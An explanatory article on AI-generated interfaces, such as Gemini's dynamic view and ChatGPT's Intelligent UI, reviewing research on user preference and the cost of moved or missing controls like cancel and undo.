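# Temporary AI-generated interfaces and the loss of stable user controls

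## What are AI-generated interfaces, and which controls are at stake?

A generative interface is a screen, or part of one, that an AI model composes or codes at the time of use, in response to a request. Someone who asks a chat assistant how to split a restaurant bill may now get a small calculator with fields for the total, the tip and the number of diners, instead of a paragraph of text. The model determines the fields, their labels and where the buttons go. If the person then adds that two diners drank no wine, the model may replace the calculator with a different one. A regeneration is the replacement of an interface after a new request or a change of context.

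In most software, unlike in AI-generated interfaces, a design team settles the layout before release, and everyone on the same version gets the same screens until the next update. As people learn the screens, they stop reading labels and reach for the place where the button was last time. Help pages and telephone support also rely on this stability, since an instruction such as "open Settings, then Security" works only while Settings stays in the same place.

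Generated screens give up some of that stability to fit the request more closely, and researchers have begun to measure whether people like the tradeoff. The controls most at risk are the ones people need when something has gone wrong or is about to: stop, cancel, undo, the settings menu, the link that ends a subscription, and the refund terms. People rarely open a travel app to use its cancel button, so a screen designed around their request can easily lack one. A persistent control is one that keeps its meaning and effect, and can still be found, each time the interface is regenerated.

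In most products the model generates the content and controls for only part of the screen, called the generated region. The application or the operating system draws the rest, called the host frame, which the model cannot change. In a chat application the host frame usually holds the message box, the list of past conversations and the settings menu. A cancel button in the generated region may disappear with the model's next answer, while one in the host frame stays unless the company redesigns the application.

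### How a model produces an interface

The most restricted method is selection. Programmers build a fixed set of interface parts in advance, such as buttons, date pickers and cards, called a component catalogue. The model must choose from these parts and fill in the words and values. Microsoft describes a simple example, a chatbot tool called Promptions. When the user types a prompt, a component sends it to a model in a separate call, along with the conversation so far. The model returns options for refining the answer, each with a starting value, and the application shows them as radio buttons, checkboxes or toggles. Whenever the user changes one, the model writes the answer again. The model writes the options and their labels, but the programmers determine how a checkbox behaves.

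OpenAI publishes a larger set of buttons, cards, input controls and layout components for developers who build apps inside ChatGPT, all designed to match ChatGPT's own look. Developers choose which components to use, but a model could choose from a similar set.

A model can also write a description of the whole screen and leave the drawing to the application. The description is declarative, meaning it lists what should be on the screen (a card with a heading, a date field and two buttons, say) and contains no program steps. The application draws each part with its own code. Lossless Group's profile of the open-source framework OpenUI gives three reasons for designing a special language for these descriptions. The language uses 47 to 67 per cent fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) than the same interface in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The application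 can start drawing before the description is complete. And the model cannot make up new components, because it can use only those in a typed library, where each component accepts only certain kinds of value. Google's A2UI is another format of this kind.

A typed library prevents the model from inventing parts, but it does not by itself ensure that there is a cancel button, because a description without one can be valid. It also does not guarantee that a button labelled "Cancel" triggers a cancellation if the library lets the model set the label and the action separately.

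In the third method, the model writes the interface as a program, typically in the HTML, CSS and JavaScript used for web pages, and the application runs it. The model now determines both what a button looks like and what happens when someone presses it. This allows screens that no catalogue provides for, such as a working model of a fractal or a game about fractions. But the application has no ready-made "cancel booking" part that its programmers have already tested. They can still limit what the generated program can access, for instance by blocking direct access to payments.

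Products can mix the three. For example, a company might let a model code a chart freely but require it to use a tested component for anything that costs money.

### Gemini and ChatGPT

Google added generative interfaces to its Gemini app in November 2025, alongside the Gemini 3 models, as two experiments called dynamic view and visual layout. According to BGR's *Generative UI Is One Of Gemini 3 Pro's Best New Features*, ChatGPT and other competitors lacked the feature at the time. Google Research's *Generative UI* explains that in dynamic view, Gemini designs and codes a customized interactive response for each prompt. This is the full-code method. The prompt can be a single word or a long set of instructions. Google's examples include a page of tailored fashion advice, a lesson on fractals and a mathematics game for children.

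OpenAI followed on 7 October 2026 with Intelligent UI, which it released alongside its GPT-6 models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT can combine text, visuals and interactive elements to fit the question. It can choose the format automatically, without a special prompt, and can still answer in plain text where that works best. *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026), a guide from the trade blog Digital Matters, relays OpenAI's examples. One is a Sunday roast recipe with a timed checklist and a shopping list that recalculates when the user changes the number of guests. Another is a bicycle diagram on which the user taps a part to learn its function.

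OpenAI attributes the speed of these screens to a library of components and a compiler, a program that turns the model's output into a working interface while the model is still writing. Intelligent UI is therefore closer to the declarative method than to Gemini's free coding, although OpenAI's short account leaves unclear how much freedom the model has. GPT-6 can also start its answer early and add findings as it continues to search or reason, so the screen may grow while someone is using it. On any screen, new content above a button can push the button down just as someone is about to tap it.

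Subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got Intelligent UI first. According to the release notes, users of the free version and of Go, a cheaper plan, were due to get it the following day. However, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, lists the older GPT-5.6 Luna model for these two tiers and describes Intelligent UI as a GPT-6 feature, so it is unclear whether free users have it. The two documents agree on the other four plans. Intelligent UI works on the web and in updated apps, at every thinking level from Instant to Extra High. It does not work with the Pro level, which runs on another model, or in the older desktop apps for macOS and Windows. Enterprise administrators can withhold access to GPT-6, but Digital Matters found no separate switch for turning off Intelligent UI alone.

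What a user does in one of these screens lasts for a limited time. According to OpenAI's help article on Intelligent UI, as reported by Digital Matters, some components keep their state and checklists can survive a refresh of the chat, so the ticks on the roast checklist may still be there after the page reloads. State does not carry over from one chat to another, and OpenAI adds that changing one conversation's appearance does not affect the user's other chats. This keeps an unwanted change from spreading, but a person who has got the model to produce a layout that suits them, with large buttons and the total always at the top, will probably have to ask for it again in a new chat.

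A company can choose to keep generated material in a fixed place. ChatGPT, for example, gained flashcards two weeks before Intelligent UI. The model writes the cards, and ChatGPT automatically saves them in the user's library, where the user can reopen them.

A user who wants fewer visual elements can open Settings on the web version and turn off "Layout and visuals". According to OpenAI's help page, some elements may still appear, and the setting does not bring back a classic or text-only ChatGPT. Paying users can apparently also avoid Intelligent UI, which comes only with GPT-6, by selecting the older GPT-5.6 Sol in the model menu, though that means giving up the newer model. Both controls sit in the host frame, so OpenAI can write instructions for finding them. It could not do this for a button inside an answer that ChatGPT has yet to generate.

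### Affordances and signifiers

Separating an action from the sign that shows it is available helps describe what is lost when a screen changes. The American psychologist James Gibson coined the word affordance for the possibilities that an environment offers an animal. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he stressed that these depend on both the animal and the object. A knee-high ledge affords sitting to an adult but not to a toddler, whether or not either of them notices it. In software, an affordance is an action that an object or screen makes possible for a given user. For example, a cancel icon that responds only to a mouse does not afford cancelling to someone who works by keyboard.

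Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the term "affordance" into design in 1988 with the book now titled *The Design of Everyday Things*. Designers soon used it for visible cues as well, speaking of "adding an affordance" when they drew a button. Norman later proposed the term "signifier" for a cue, such as a label or an icon, that shows the user an action is possible. In a booking panel, the user's ability to cancel the booking is the affordance, and the word "Cancel" on a grey rectangle is the signifier.

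An interface's signifiers may not match its affordances. William Gaver, a researcher in human-computer interaction, pointed out in 1991 that an affordance may be hidden, when an action is possible but nothing shows it, or false, when something suggests an action that is not possible. Designers and testers of conventional software have months to notice such a mismatch. In a generative interface, the model takes seconds to produce the signifiers and, to varying degrees, the actions behind them, and the user is often the first person to see the result.

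### A weekend trip

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a weekend trip. The assistant draws a booking panel that shows a train, a hotel and the total price, with "Confirm" and "Cancel" buttons. The user says a later train would be better, and the assistant redraws the panel. It redraws the panel again after a question about breakfast and after every message that follows. During the conversation, the user confirms three things.

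| Purchase | Terms | What the user may want later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train tickets | Refundable | To cancel and get the money back |
| Hotel room | Non-refundable | To check the terms before paying, since cancelling afterwards returns nothing |
| Membership of a travel club, for a discount | Free trial that renews for a fee | To end the trial before the renewal date |

The case is invented, but the functions it combines already exist. OpenAI advises developers of ChatGPT apps to use a small card inside the conversation for a single action or decision, such as confirming a booking. Since late September 2026, plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, have been able to show their own panels and forms. OpenAI's help centre index, *ChatGPT*, lists a guide to reviewing and approving purchases with a payment card stored in the assistant. OpenAI presents Intelligent UI mostly as a way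 to provide explanations and small tools. A panel that handles money and changes with every message would combine functions that are now separate.

The user of such a panel can lose the cancel button in three ways.

The cancel control may be absent. After the user asks about breakfast, the assistant generates an itinerary with a map and the hotel's breakfast hours, but it no longer includes a way to cancel anything. The train company would still refund the tickets through its own website, but a user who has dealt only with the assistant may not know which company to contact.

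A control may be present but moved or renamed. For example, "Cancel" may move from beside the price to a three-dot menu, where it is called "Change plans". It still does the same thing, and a patient user will find it. Ordinary redesigns already cause this trouble, and ChatGPT users complained about two in 2026. In July, OpenAI restored conversation history and simplified switching between modes after complaints about its new desktop app, as Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign*. In December, users of the redesigned mobile app missed shortcuts and an option to return to the classic layout, and OpenAI hinted that it might bring back the dedicated button for a new chat, according to Keverenge (2026) in *ChatGPT's new mobile UI draws complaints over navigation, customization, and more*.

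Neither episode involved a generative interface, and complaints in the press do not show how many people had difficulty. But the episodes do show that when everyone has the same screen, thousands of users can notice that a button is gone, describe it to each other and ask the company to put it back. If each user's panel is different and lasts for one message, users may have no shared button to complain about.

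A control may also look the same but do something different. Before payment, "Cancel" discarded the user's selection. After payment, the assistant draws the same grey button in the same corner, but it now only closes the panel. The user presses it, sees the booking disappear from the screen and believes the trip is cancelled. They discover the mistake on a bank statement, after the train has left and it is too late for a refund. A missing button would at least have prompted them to look for it, but here they see no sign of a problem. They press the button without reading it because it has always done the same thing, a habit that saves time in stable software but causes the mistake here.

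Which of these losses a product risks depends partly on how the model generates the panel. If the catalogue contains a "cancel booking" component whose label and action are locked together, the model can omit or misplace the component but cannot attach its label to another action. If the model writes the panel's full code, all three losses are possible unless the application itself draws the control in the host frame, where the model cannot change it.

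The travel club trial also raises a timing problem because it renews days after the trip, when the user has closed the conversation and the panel that started the trial is gone. If the user opens a new chat to cancel, the assistant will generate a new interface, which may not carry over anything from the old panel's state. The user needs a way to end the trial that does not depend on finding the original conversation.

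## Do people prefer generated interfaces, and does the preference last?

When people see a text answer and a generated page side by side, most choose the page, often by a wide margin. Two research groups have found this with different systems and different raters. Far fewer studies follow people past the first screen, and their results are less favourable to generated pages.

One argument for generated interfaces is that many everyday tasks require several applications. *Generative and Malleable User Interfaces with Generative and Evolving Task-Driven Data Model* (Cao, Jiang and Xia, 2025) gives the example of a dinner party. The host has to set a date, invite guests, choose dishes, compare wines and plan a shopping trip, using a small part of several applications. A dedicated dinner-party application would fill up with features that most hosts never use, but a model can build one for a single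 party. One participant in the paper's user study said that existing apps often gave them about 80 per cent of what they wanted but no way to add the rest, such as a tool for splitting the costs of a road trip.

Generated interfaces can also reduce the number of exchanges a task takes. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), six reviewers worked through 100 tasks. For each task, three reviewers chosen at random exchanged text messages with an AI agent, while the other three used an interface that a model generated on the spot from the same information. The text group needed 3.4 rounds on average and the interface group 1.2. The researchers counted a submitted form as one round however many fields the reviewer had changed, so the figures overstate the saving in effort. Filling in four boxes supplies as much information as answering four questions, but the user waits for the system once instead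 of four times.

### Side-by-side comparisons

Google Research compared five ways of answering the same prompt: plain text, text in markdown (the headings, bullet points and tables that chat assistants normally use), a page that its generative system coded, a page that a human web developer made for that prompt, and the top result from Google Search. The team took 100 random prompts from LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, and dropped eight as nonsensical or sensitive. Raters saw two formats at a time and chose the left, the right or neither, and two raters judged each pair. The team then repeated the test with 100 information-seeking prompts of its own, such as "History of tea" and "is 897 prime?".

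The first figure in the table is the share of judgements that favoured the generated page, and the second is the share that favoured the alternative. Raters were neutral in the remaining cases.

| Alternative to the generated page | LMArena prompts | Information-seeking prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 97.0% to 3.0% | 95.5% to 3.5% |
| Text in markdown | 82.8% to 13.9% | 90.5% to 6.5% |
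| Top search result | 90.0% to 6.7% | 73.5% to 19.0% |
| Page by a human expert | 35.3% to 50.0% | 30.0% to 55.5% |

People preferred the generated pages to every alternative except the experts' pages. The team describes the generated pages as at least comparable to the expert pages in half of cases, counting both wins and neutral judgements. On the information-seeking prompts, the figure was 44.5 per cent.

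The experts were 18 freelancers hired through Upwork. The team paid them $100 to $130 a page, let them use AI tools and declined to answer follow-up questions. The test therefore compares a minute or two of a model's work with three to five hours, on average, of one developer's. A travel or banking app that a company has refined with its users for years would be harder to beat. The team has published the freelancers' pages as a dataset called PAGEN so that others can run the same test.

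The raters also never had to wait, because they saw finished pages that the team had stored in advance. The system itself often took a minute or two to make a page, though a user could start on a partly drawn one in about half that time. Someone who wants to know whether 897 is prime might prefer one line of text now to a polished page a minute later. Newer products have shortened the wait. In *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, Pathak (2026) got a bill splitter from ChatGPT in a couple of seconds. Newer models also make fewer mistakes. On the LMArena prompts, 29 per cent of the results from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash contained errors, compared with none from Gemini 3.

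Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate system in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*. To answer a query, the model first lists what the user needs, then maps the views of the interface and the routes between them. For each component, it writes a finite state machine, which lists the states the component can be in, the events that can occur and the state that follows each event. A help window, for example, starts closed and opens when the user clicks "Help". The model then writes several versions of the code, scores them against criteria it wrote for that query, and reworks the best one until a version scores 90 out of 100 or five rounds have passed. This can take several minutes. The test set, called UIX, contains 100 queries written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in ten fields, from data analysis to translation. Half are under 15 words and half include detailed background.

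The researchers recruited 428 people in the United States, all regular chatbot users with a degree, and had three people judge each pair of answers. The majority preferred the generated interface to Claude 3.7's text on 84 per cent of queries and preferred the text on 12 per cent. Against text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 69 and 30 per cent. The lead over GPT-4o was widest on appearance, where the interface won on 80 per cent of queries. On efficiency, the interface won only 54 per cent and the text 41 per cent. The comparison with Claude somewhat overstates the interface's lead, because the researchers removed the interactive panels that Claude 3.7 had added to 26 per cent of its answers. Judges favoured the interface for 93.8 per cent of queries about data analysis but for only half of those about advanced AI methods, where the researchers think a step-by-step explanation in text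 still works well.

The generated interface's lead shrank when people judged answers to their own questions. Seventy-six participants each supplied five queries of the kind they normally put to a chatbot, then compared a generated interface with a chat answer for each. They preferred the interface for 50.8 per cent of the 380 queries and the chat answer for 41.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their main result, but the lead was just under ten percentage points, compared with 39 over GPT-4o and 72 over Claude 3.7. The drop may be partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash produced both answers this time, and partly because the judges now knew what they wanted from the answer. Some participants had a strong preference, with 30.3 per cent choosing the interface for at least four of their five queries and 18.4 per cent choosing chat that often. Those who strongly preferred chat would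 probably gain more from a setting that reliably brings back plain text than from a better generated interface.

### What one look leaves out

In both studies, raters examined an answer, judged it and moved on. They did not ask follow-up questions that changed the page, or return a day later to look for something. The pages also handled no consequential tasks. Google's information-seeking prompts ask for explanations, comparisons, plans and games, and none asks the system to buy or cancel anything, so raters had no reason to mark a page down for lacking a cancel button.

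First impressions of a generated interface can be too harsh or too favourable. People judge a new kind of screen more harshly when it is unfamiliar. One of Chen and colleagues' judges, for example, pointed out that most people already know how to use a chatbot. That objection should fade with practice, provided the screen stays the same for long enough to practise on. A tidy layout, however, impresses people before they have found out whether its parts work. When judges commented on credibility, 86.5 per cent of them favoured the generated interface, and some did so even though they thought both answers reasonable.

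Pathak's trial of four small apps in ChatGPT illustrates the difference, although it is only one journalist's experience. The bill splitter and a planner for a three-day trip worked well, but the two apps Pathak had hoped to come back to were disappointing. A coffee-brewing companion looked impressive, with preset recipes, adjustable quantities, a timer and a journal for tasting notes. But the timer did not run even after ChatGPT rebuilt the whole app, and the notes were lost when the session ended. A Formula 1 page carried a notice that it would not update itself, so Pathak would have to run the prompt again the following week.

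People may also want changes that they don't ask for. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people screens that Anthropic's Claude had generated in advance for three tasks, including drafting a cover letter, and asked what they would keep or change. The participants named 332 changes, 123 of them about how a component behaved, but they did not always intend to ask for them. One would ask the system only for big changes, because they were "afraid that it would not know where 'here' is" and would redesign everything. Another had asked a system to add something to an interface, received a rebuilt one and concluded that editing was impossible. The researchers also followed three people through three days of use, which is unusually long for this field. By the end, the three had clearer preferences about how the system should ask them questions. Three people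 are too few to generalise from, and the study did not test whether they still preferred generated screens to text.

### Approval over a session: the Maru study

In *Maru*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured approval while the interface kept changing. Maru is a chat system that answers with interactive tables, maps, boards and timelines. It records how the user has organised the information and turns this into rules for later screens. The researchers compared it with a baseline that offered the same layouts and interactions but kept no rules. For each new screen, the baseline's model still received a summary of the previous screen and a log of the user's actions, such as moving an apartment to a tab called "To Consider". The prompts for the two versions were about equally long. The study therefore tests whether explicit rules help when the model already has a record of the user's past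 actions.

Twelve people took part, with an average age of 24, and all of them used language models daily or nearly so. Each did three sessions. In the first two, of 25 minutes each, they compared graduate programmes or jobs and planned a picnic for about 15 people. They did one task with Maru and the other with the baseline, and the researchers varied the order. In the third session, of 20 minutes, they used Maru for a task of their own. Participants accepted or rejected each generated screen according to whether it fitted their needs.

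In the first half of a session, participants approved of 71 per cent of the baseline's screens and 74 per cent of Maru's. In the second half, approval fell to 33 per cent for the baseline and 61 per cent for Maru.

Approval of the baseline showed a statistically clear decline. The odds of approval (approvals divided by rejections) in the second half were about a fifth of those in the first, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of 0.08 to 0.45. For Maru the ratio was 0.63, with an interval from 0.15 to 2.65. That interval is consistent with no decline or with one as steep as the baseline's, so the study cannot show that approval of Maru did not decline. The evidence is stronger that Maru did better overall, with odds of approval about twice the baseline's (2.08, with an interval from 1.25 to 3.47). Participants also reached a satisfactory screen after an average of 5.6 generations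 with Maru, against 7.8 with the baseline, and nine of the twelve felt that Maru fitted their preferences better.

Participants were rejecting particular screens, and the study had no text-only version, so these figures do not show that people would have preferred plain text by the end. Some decline is also natural as a task goes on, because each choice a person settles on, such as a neighbourhood or a budget, adds a requirement that the next screen has to meet. But this applies to both versions, and the baseline fell much further.

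People found ways around the baseline's failures to carry information from one screen to the next. When one participant asked it to add activities to a calendar it had made, it produced a new calendar that ignored the first. Some people pasted in their previous query and added the new condition at the end. Others stopped asking for new screens and went back to an earlier one, which still kept its own state, in effect turning the generative interface back into a fixed one. With Maru, people could write less as they went on. Their average query shrank from 28.7 words in the first half of a session to 18.1 in the second, while the baseline average shrank only from 21.8 to 19.3.

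But Maru did not make people feel much more in control. They rated their control at 3.25 out of 5 with Maru and 3.00 with the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues point out that people steered both versions by typing and by handling items on the screen. Maru also had a panel where users could inspect, edit and delete the rules, but few people used it. Only 29 of the 838 rules that the researchers traced to users came from the panel. A system can apparently guess right more often without making people feel more in control.

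Maru also applied old rules to new tasks. One participant moved from comparing PhD programmes to looking for research labs and rejected three screens in a row, each of which still applied five or six rules about the cost of living. Another, who was planning a picnic, found an "Off-campus" group from the venue search among the food recommendations. Participants rejected 23 per cent of the screens when Maru applied rules from another topic, compared with 18 per cent when the rules matched the topic.

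That gap is modest, and the number of rules may have done more harm. Maru never merged or retired a rule, and the average number of active rules rose from 15 in the first quarter of a session to 102 in the last. The two participants with the most rules, 194 and 198, approved of 33 and 50 per cent of their screens, the lowest rates in the study, though two people are too few to establish a cause. Kim and colleagues suggest tying each rule to the task it came from and letting rules lapse when the user stops acting on them, which would address both problems.

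All of this concerns layout and the organisation of content. Maru's rules record how a user groups items, which details belong to which item, what comes first and what the user's own terms mean. No type of rule keeps a stop button in the same place, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone could find stop, undo or the settings after a regeneration. Participants could see at once that a calendar was gone, but they might not have missed an undo button until they needed it. Experiments on menus whose items move come closer to measuring the effect of a misplaced control.

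### Three ways to carry structure forward

Maru stores rules about how the user organises information. Other systems store a model of the task or the screen itself. All of these systems carry over something from the user's own session, whereas *GUIDE* (2026) lets designers make generated screens conform to their own reference designs.

When a person looking for an apartment with Maru sees the first screen, Maru derives a few starting rules from the screen's structure, such as grouping the listings by neighbourhood. The person then adds rules through ordinary use. If they type that "affordable" means under $1,800 a month, a language model turns the sentence into a rule about vocabulary. If they drag a listing into a new column called "Strong Candidates", the program updates the grouping rule directly, without generating a new screen. Maru ties the rules to the listings through permanent identifiers,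 so a listing stays in its group even if its name changes.

Suppose the user asks for a schedule of visits on Saturday. The language model receives the request with all the active rules and picks those that seem relevant. It chooses from a component catalogue of 16 layouts, guided by the rules on grouping and nesting, then fills in the content, also using the rules on ranking and vocabulary. The result may be a timeline that looks nothing like the earlier columns but keeps the user's neighbourhoods, priorities and definition of "affordable". The weak point is the choice of rules, because the model can pick one the user no longer needs, which is how living costs got into the search for a lab. A rule makes a structure more likely to return but does not guarantee it.

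Cao and colleagues' prototype, Jelly, stores a model of the task. When someone asks it to plan a dinner party, a language model first writes a schema, which lists the kinds of things involved (guests, dishes, ingredients, shops), their attributes and the links between them. The language model also writes dependencies. Each dependency has a source, a target, a description of their relationship and a mechanism that either updates or checks the target. For example, changing the quantity of an ingredient updates the calories of the dish, and in a travel plan Jelly rejects a checkout date before the check-in date. After adding data, the language model labels the attributes to show what they are for, how they should appear and whether the user may edit them. Fixed rules then turn the labels into parts of the screen. An editable date with the label "time" becomes a calendar and remains one as long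 as the label stays the same.

A follow-up request changes the data model, and the screen changes to match. When the host types that she and Alice are vegan, Jelly adds a dietary restrictions attribute to guests and a suitability attribute to dishes, and flags the dishes that break the restrictions, without having to rebuild the guest list or the calendar. Users can inspect the schema in a side panel, delete attributes with a button and add new ones through the chat. Each chat message preserves the data model and interface as they were at that point, so a user who dislikes a change can click on an earlier message to restore that workspace. Restoring it does not reverse anything the user has done outside Jelly.

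Eight people tried Jelly on two tasks each in a single visit of about 80 minutes. All eight strongly agreed that it maintained continuity as their tasks evolved, and two valued being able to adjust one part without resetting the whole layout. Jelly mishandled three of the 120 logged follow-up messages. One was a request for smaller text, which the prototype could not provide, and the other two were requests for different types of activity in separate rows. Only three participants found the view of the schema useful, and the rest relied on the generated screen. The study did not compare Jelly with another system, so the participants' enthusiasm is weaker evidence than the approval rates in the Maru study. In a separate test with 50 prompts, reviewers judged about 91 per cent of the dependencies correct, and the common errors were redundant links and links that ran in the wrong direction. Because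 the model is stored, such a link will stay in place from one screen to the next unless someone notices it.

*Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* (Shin, Eslami and Sewak, 2025) describes a Google prototype that imitates a computer desktop and can keep whole screens. The model generates a new screen after every click. It receives fixed rules for the overall style and the home screen, along with a record of the latest click (which button, in which app, with what text). It can also receive a list of earlier clicks. Even with that list, the model generates each screen from scratch, and a user who opens the same folder twice may find entirely different contents.

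The developers therefore added an optional store. When a user first reaches a screen, the system generates it and saves it in a map of the places the user has visited. When the user returns, the system shows the saved version without calling the model. The map lasts for one session. Shin and colleagues note that developers could instead lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies, but that this can reduce quality.

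A stored screen keeps every button, label and position unchanged, which neither Maru's rules nor Jelly's data model can ensure. But it helps only when the user returns to the same place. A new request still produces a new screen, and the model may put "Cancel" somewhere else. A stored screen can also be out of date. On the weekend trip, a booking panel saved before payment would come back with a "Cancel" button that only discards a selection, although the user now has a paid booking to cancel. A company that stored such panels would have to decide when each one expires. Google could leave that question open in its prototype because the files were invented and no real payments were involved.

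## What does it cost people when controls move or change?

People who use the same menu every day stop reading it because they remember roughly where each item is. If an item has moved, they look in the wrong place and have to search for it. Researchers have studied this since the 1980s, mostly with menus that rearrange themselves, and have found that a moved item usually slows a practised user by a fraction of a second. Generated screens can also rename a control or change what it does, but there is much less evidence about the effects of those changes.

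### From searching to remembering

*Selection time for menu items*, a set of course notes, describes how practice affects the time it takes to find a menu item. Beginners may read a menu from top to bottom or jump around in it, but either way their search time grows in proportion to the number of items. Practised users remember roughly where the items they use often are, so their search time hardly depends on the length of the menu.

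This kind of memory forms quickly. Pfeuffer and Li (2018), in *Analysis and Modeling of Grid Performance on Touchscreen Mobile Devices*, asked 20 people to find app icons on a phone, in scrolling grids of 60 to 150 icons. In each grid, people went through the same 15 icons eight times. They got faster until the fifth or sixth round, then levelled off. They also began scrolling sooner and used fewer, quicker gestures, which suggests that they were learning where to go as well as what to look for. The icons were in alphabetical order, so people could guess roughly where one was before they had learned its place, a clue that generated screens rarely offer.

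Some designers have tried to make more use of this memory. In *Improving Command Selection with CommandMaps*, Scarr, Cockburn and colleagues propose flattening the layers of menus in which applications usually store commands, because the layers slow down expert users. An assistant adds such a layer when it moves "Cancel" from a booking panel into a three-dot menu.

### A model of menu performance

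In 2007, Andy Cockburn, Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg published a model that predicts how long a person takes to select a menu item. Pfeuffer and Li describe the model as combining visual search, decision and pointing, with an expertise factor that governs the shift from novice to expert.

Pointing time follows Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements. It rises with the distance to the target and falls with the target's width:

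pointing time = a + b × log₂(distance / width + 1)

The letters a and b stand for constants that researchers measure, and each formula has its own pair. Search time, which applies to novices, grows in a straight line with the number of items, n:

search time = a + b × n

Experts no longer search, but they still have to decide which of the places they know is the right one. Decision time follows the Hick-Hyman law, in which p is the probability that the person needs that particular item:

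decision time = a + b × log₂(1 / p)

When all the items in a menu are equally likely to be chosen, each doubling of their number adds the same small amount of time to the decision. This is why a long menu slows experts much less than novices.

Most people are somewhere between novice and expert, so the model mixes the two times. The mix depends on how often the person has already selected the item, t, and on the learnability of the menu, L:

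expertise = L × (1 − 1 / t)

time to find the item = (1 − expertise) × search time + expertise × decision time

L is 1 when every item stays in its place, and it falls towards 0 as positions become random. When L is 0, expertise is also 0, however often the person has used the menu. The three researchers found that the model's predictions closely matched people's actual times on four menu designs, including some that moved items.

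Suppose a booking panel has eight controls, all equally likely to be needed, and someone has used each of them ten times. The exact times vary with the person and the device, but in this example a search takes 0.3 seconds plus 0.08 seconds per control, so searching eight controls takes 0.94 seconds. A decision takes 0.24 seconds plus 0.08 seconds for each doubling of the number of choices. Going from one choice to eight takes three doublings, so deciding takes 0.48 seconds. Pointing takes, say, another 0.7 seconds wherever the controls are.

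| | Fixed positions | Random positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learnability, L | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise after ten uses | 0.9 | 0 |
| Time to find the control | 0.53 s | 0.94 s |
| Total with pointing | 1.23 s | 1.64 s |

When controls are placed randomly, the person is as slow on the tenth use as on the first. The delay is about 0.4 seconds per selection, which would annoy someone who makes hundreds of selections a day but would hardly matter to someone booking one trip. The delay grows with the number of controls. With 20 controls, the same constants give a search time of 0.72 seconds for a control in a fixed place and 1.90 seconds for one in a random place.

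The model also supports an argument for generated screens. If an assistant draws a panel with only the four controls that the task requires, a person who has never seen it needs 0.62 seconds to find one of them, slightly less than a practised user needs with 20 fixed controls. This advantage depends on the panel including the control the person wants.

Rarely used controls gain less from a fixed place. After two uses rather than ten, a person finds one of eight fixed controls in 0.71 seconds, which is 0.23 seconds faster than if the positions changed. Most people cancel bookings only occasionally, so speed alone is a weak reason to keep "Cancel" in one place. The risk that they press the wrong button, or find no button at all, is a better reason, but the model doesn't include either risk.

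A menu with random positions also leaves out surprise, because nobody has learned where its items are. When a familiar button moves, people still remember its old position. *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated user who looks in the remembered place and finds the wrong item. After a time penalty for the surprise, the user checks a few items nearby, or the rest of the group if the menu has groups. If the item has appeared in several places before, the user tries each one they still remember well enough. They search the menu item by item only if all of this fails.

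These steps are plausible assumptions about behaviour, and they suggest that repeated changes can be worse than one, because each new position may give users another place to check. The paper advises designers of adaptive menus to put frequently encountered items where users have seen them before.

### Menus that rearrange themselves

Early experiments tested whether a menu that adapts to its user is faster than one that stays the same. In Mitchell and Shneiderman's *Dynamic versus static menus* (1989), 63 people completed 24 tasks each. The menu items kept a fixed order for half of the tasks, while for the other half the program kept moving the most frequently selected items to the top, which should have shortened the search. According to a review by Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006), people were slower with the moving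 menus. They also reported feeling disoriented and strongly preferred the fixed, alphabetical menus.

Four years earlier, Saul Greenberg and Ian Witten had found the opposite with an adaptive telephone directory, which gave people a shorter path to the names they looked up most. Gajos and colleagues suggest this was because the directory had more than a thousand entries and its users were new to it. They had not yet learned where things were, so adaptation saved them steps without disrupting what they knew.

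How often controls change also seems to matter. In *Split Menus*, Sears and Shneiderman tested menus with a few frequently used items in a separate section at the top. In two studies at people's own workplaces, selection times fell by 17 to 58 per cent, depending on the site and the menu. In a controlled experiment, split menus were also faster than alphabetical ones, and people preferred them. But these menus changed at most once per session, so people could learn the new arrangement.

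Findlater and McGrenere, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), tested a split menu that changes much faster. Each of their 27 participants used three versions, each with four places in its top section. In the static version, the top four items never changed. In the adaptive version, the program could change them after every selection, keeping two places for recently used items and two for frequently used ones. In the adaptable version, the top section started empty and people filled it themselves by clicking arrows.

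The task came from 20 weeks of an office assistant's work in Microsoft Word. The researchers kept the menu structure and the order of the selections but changed the names, so knowing Word didn't help. For example, "File" became "Cities" and "New" became "Paris". People made the same 200 selections twice with each version, and the researchers compared the versions using the second round.

| Menu | Mean time for 200 selections | Mean errors | People who liked it best |
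| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 307 s | 6.8 | 4 |
| Adaptable | 319 s | 6.6 | 15 |
| Adaptive | 332 s | 6.9 | 8 |

The adaptive menu was about 8 per cent slower than the static one, or an eighth of a second per selection. This difference held whichever version people used first. However, the comparison favoured the static menu, because the researchers knew the whole task when they chose its top four items, while designers of a real product have to guess what people will need.

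The adaptable menu was as fast as the static one for the 22 people who customised it properly. Of the five who didn't, four had used it before the other two versions, so they had not yet seen how much a good top section helps. Customising took an average of 142 seconds, far more than people saved in this short experiment.

The static menu was faster than the adaptive one, but half as many people liked it best. Fifteen people found the adaptive menu the most frustrating of the three, and six complained that it was inconsistent. Others praised it, for example because it was fast before they had properly learned where things were. The side-by-side ratings that favour generated interfaces are therefore a poor guide to how quickly people can work with them.

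### Copying a control instead of moving it

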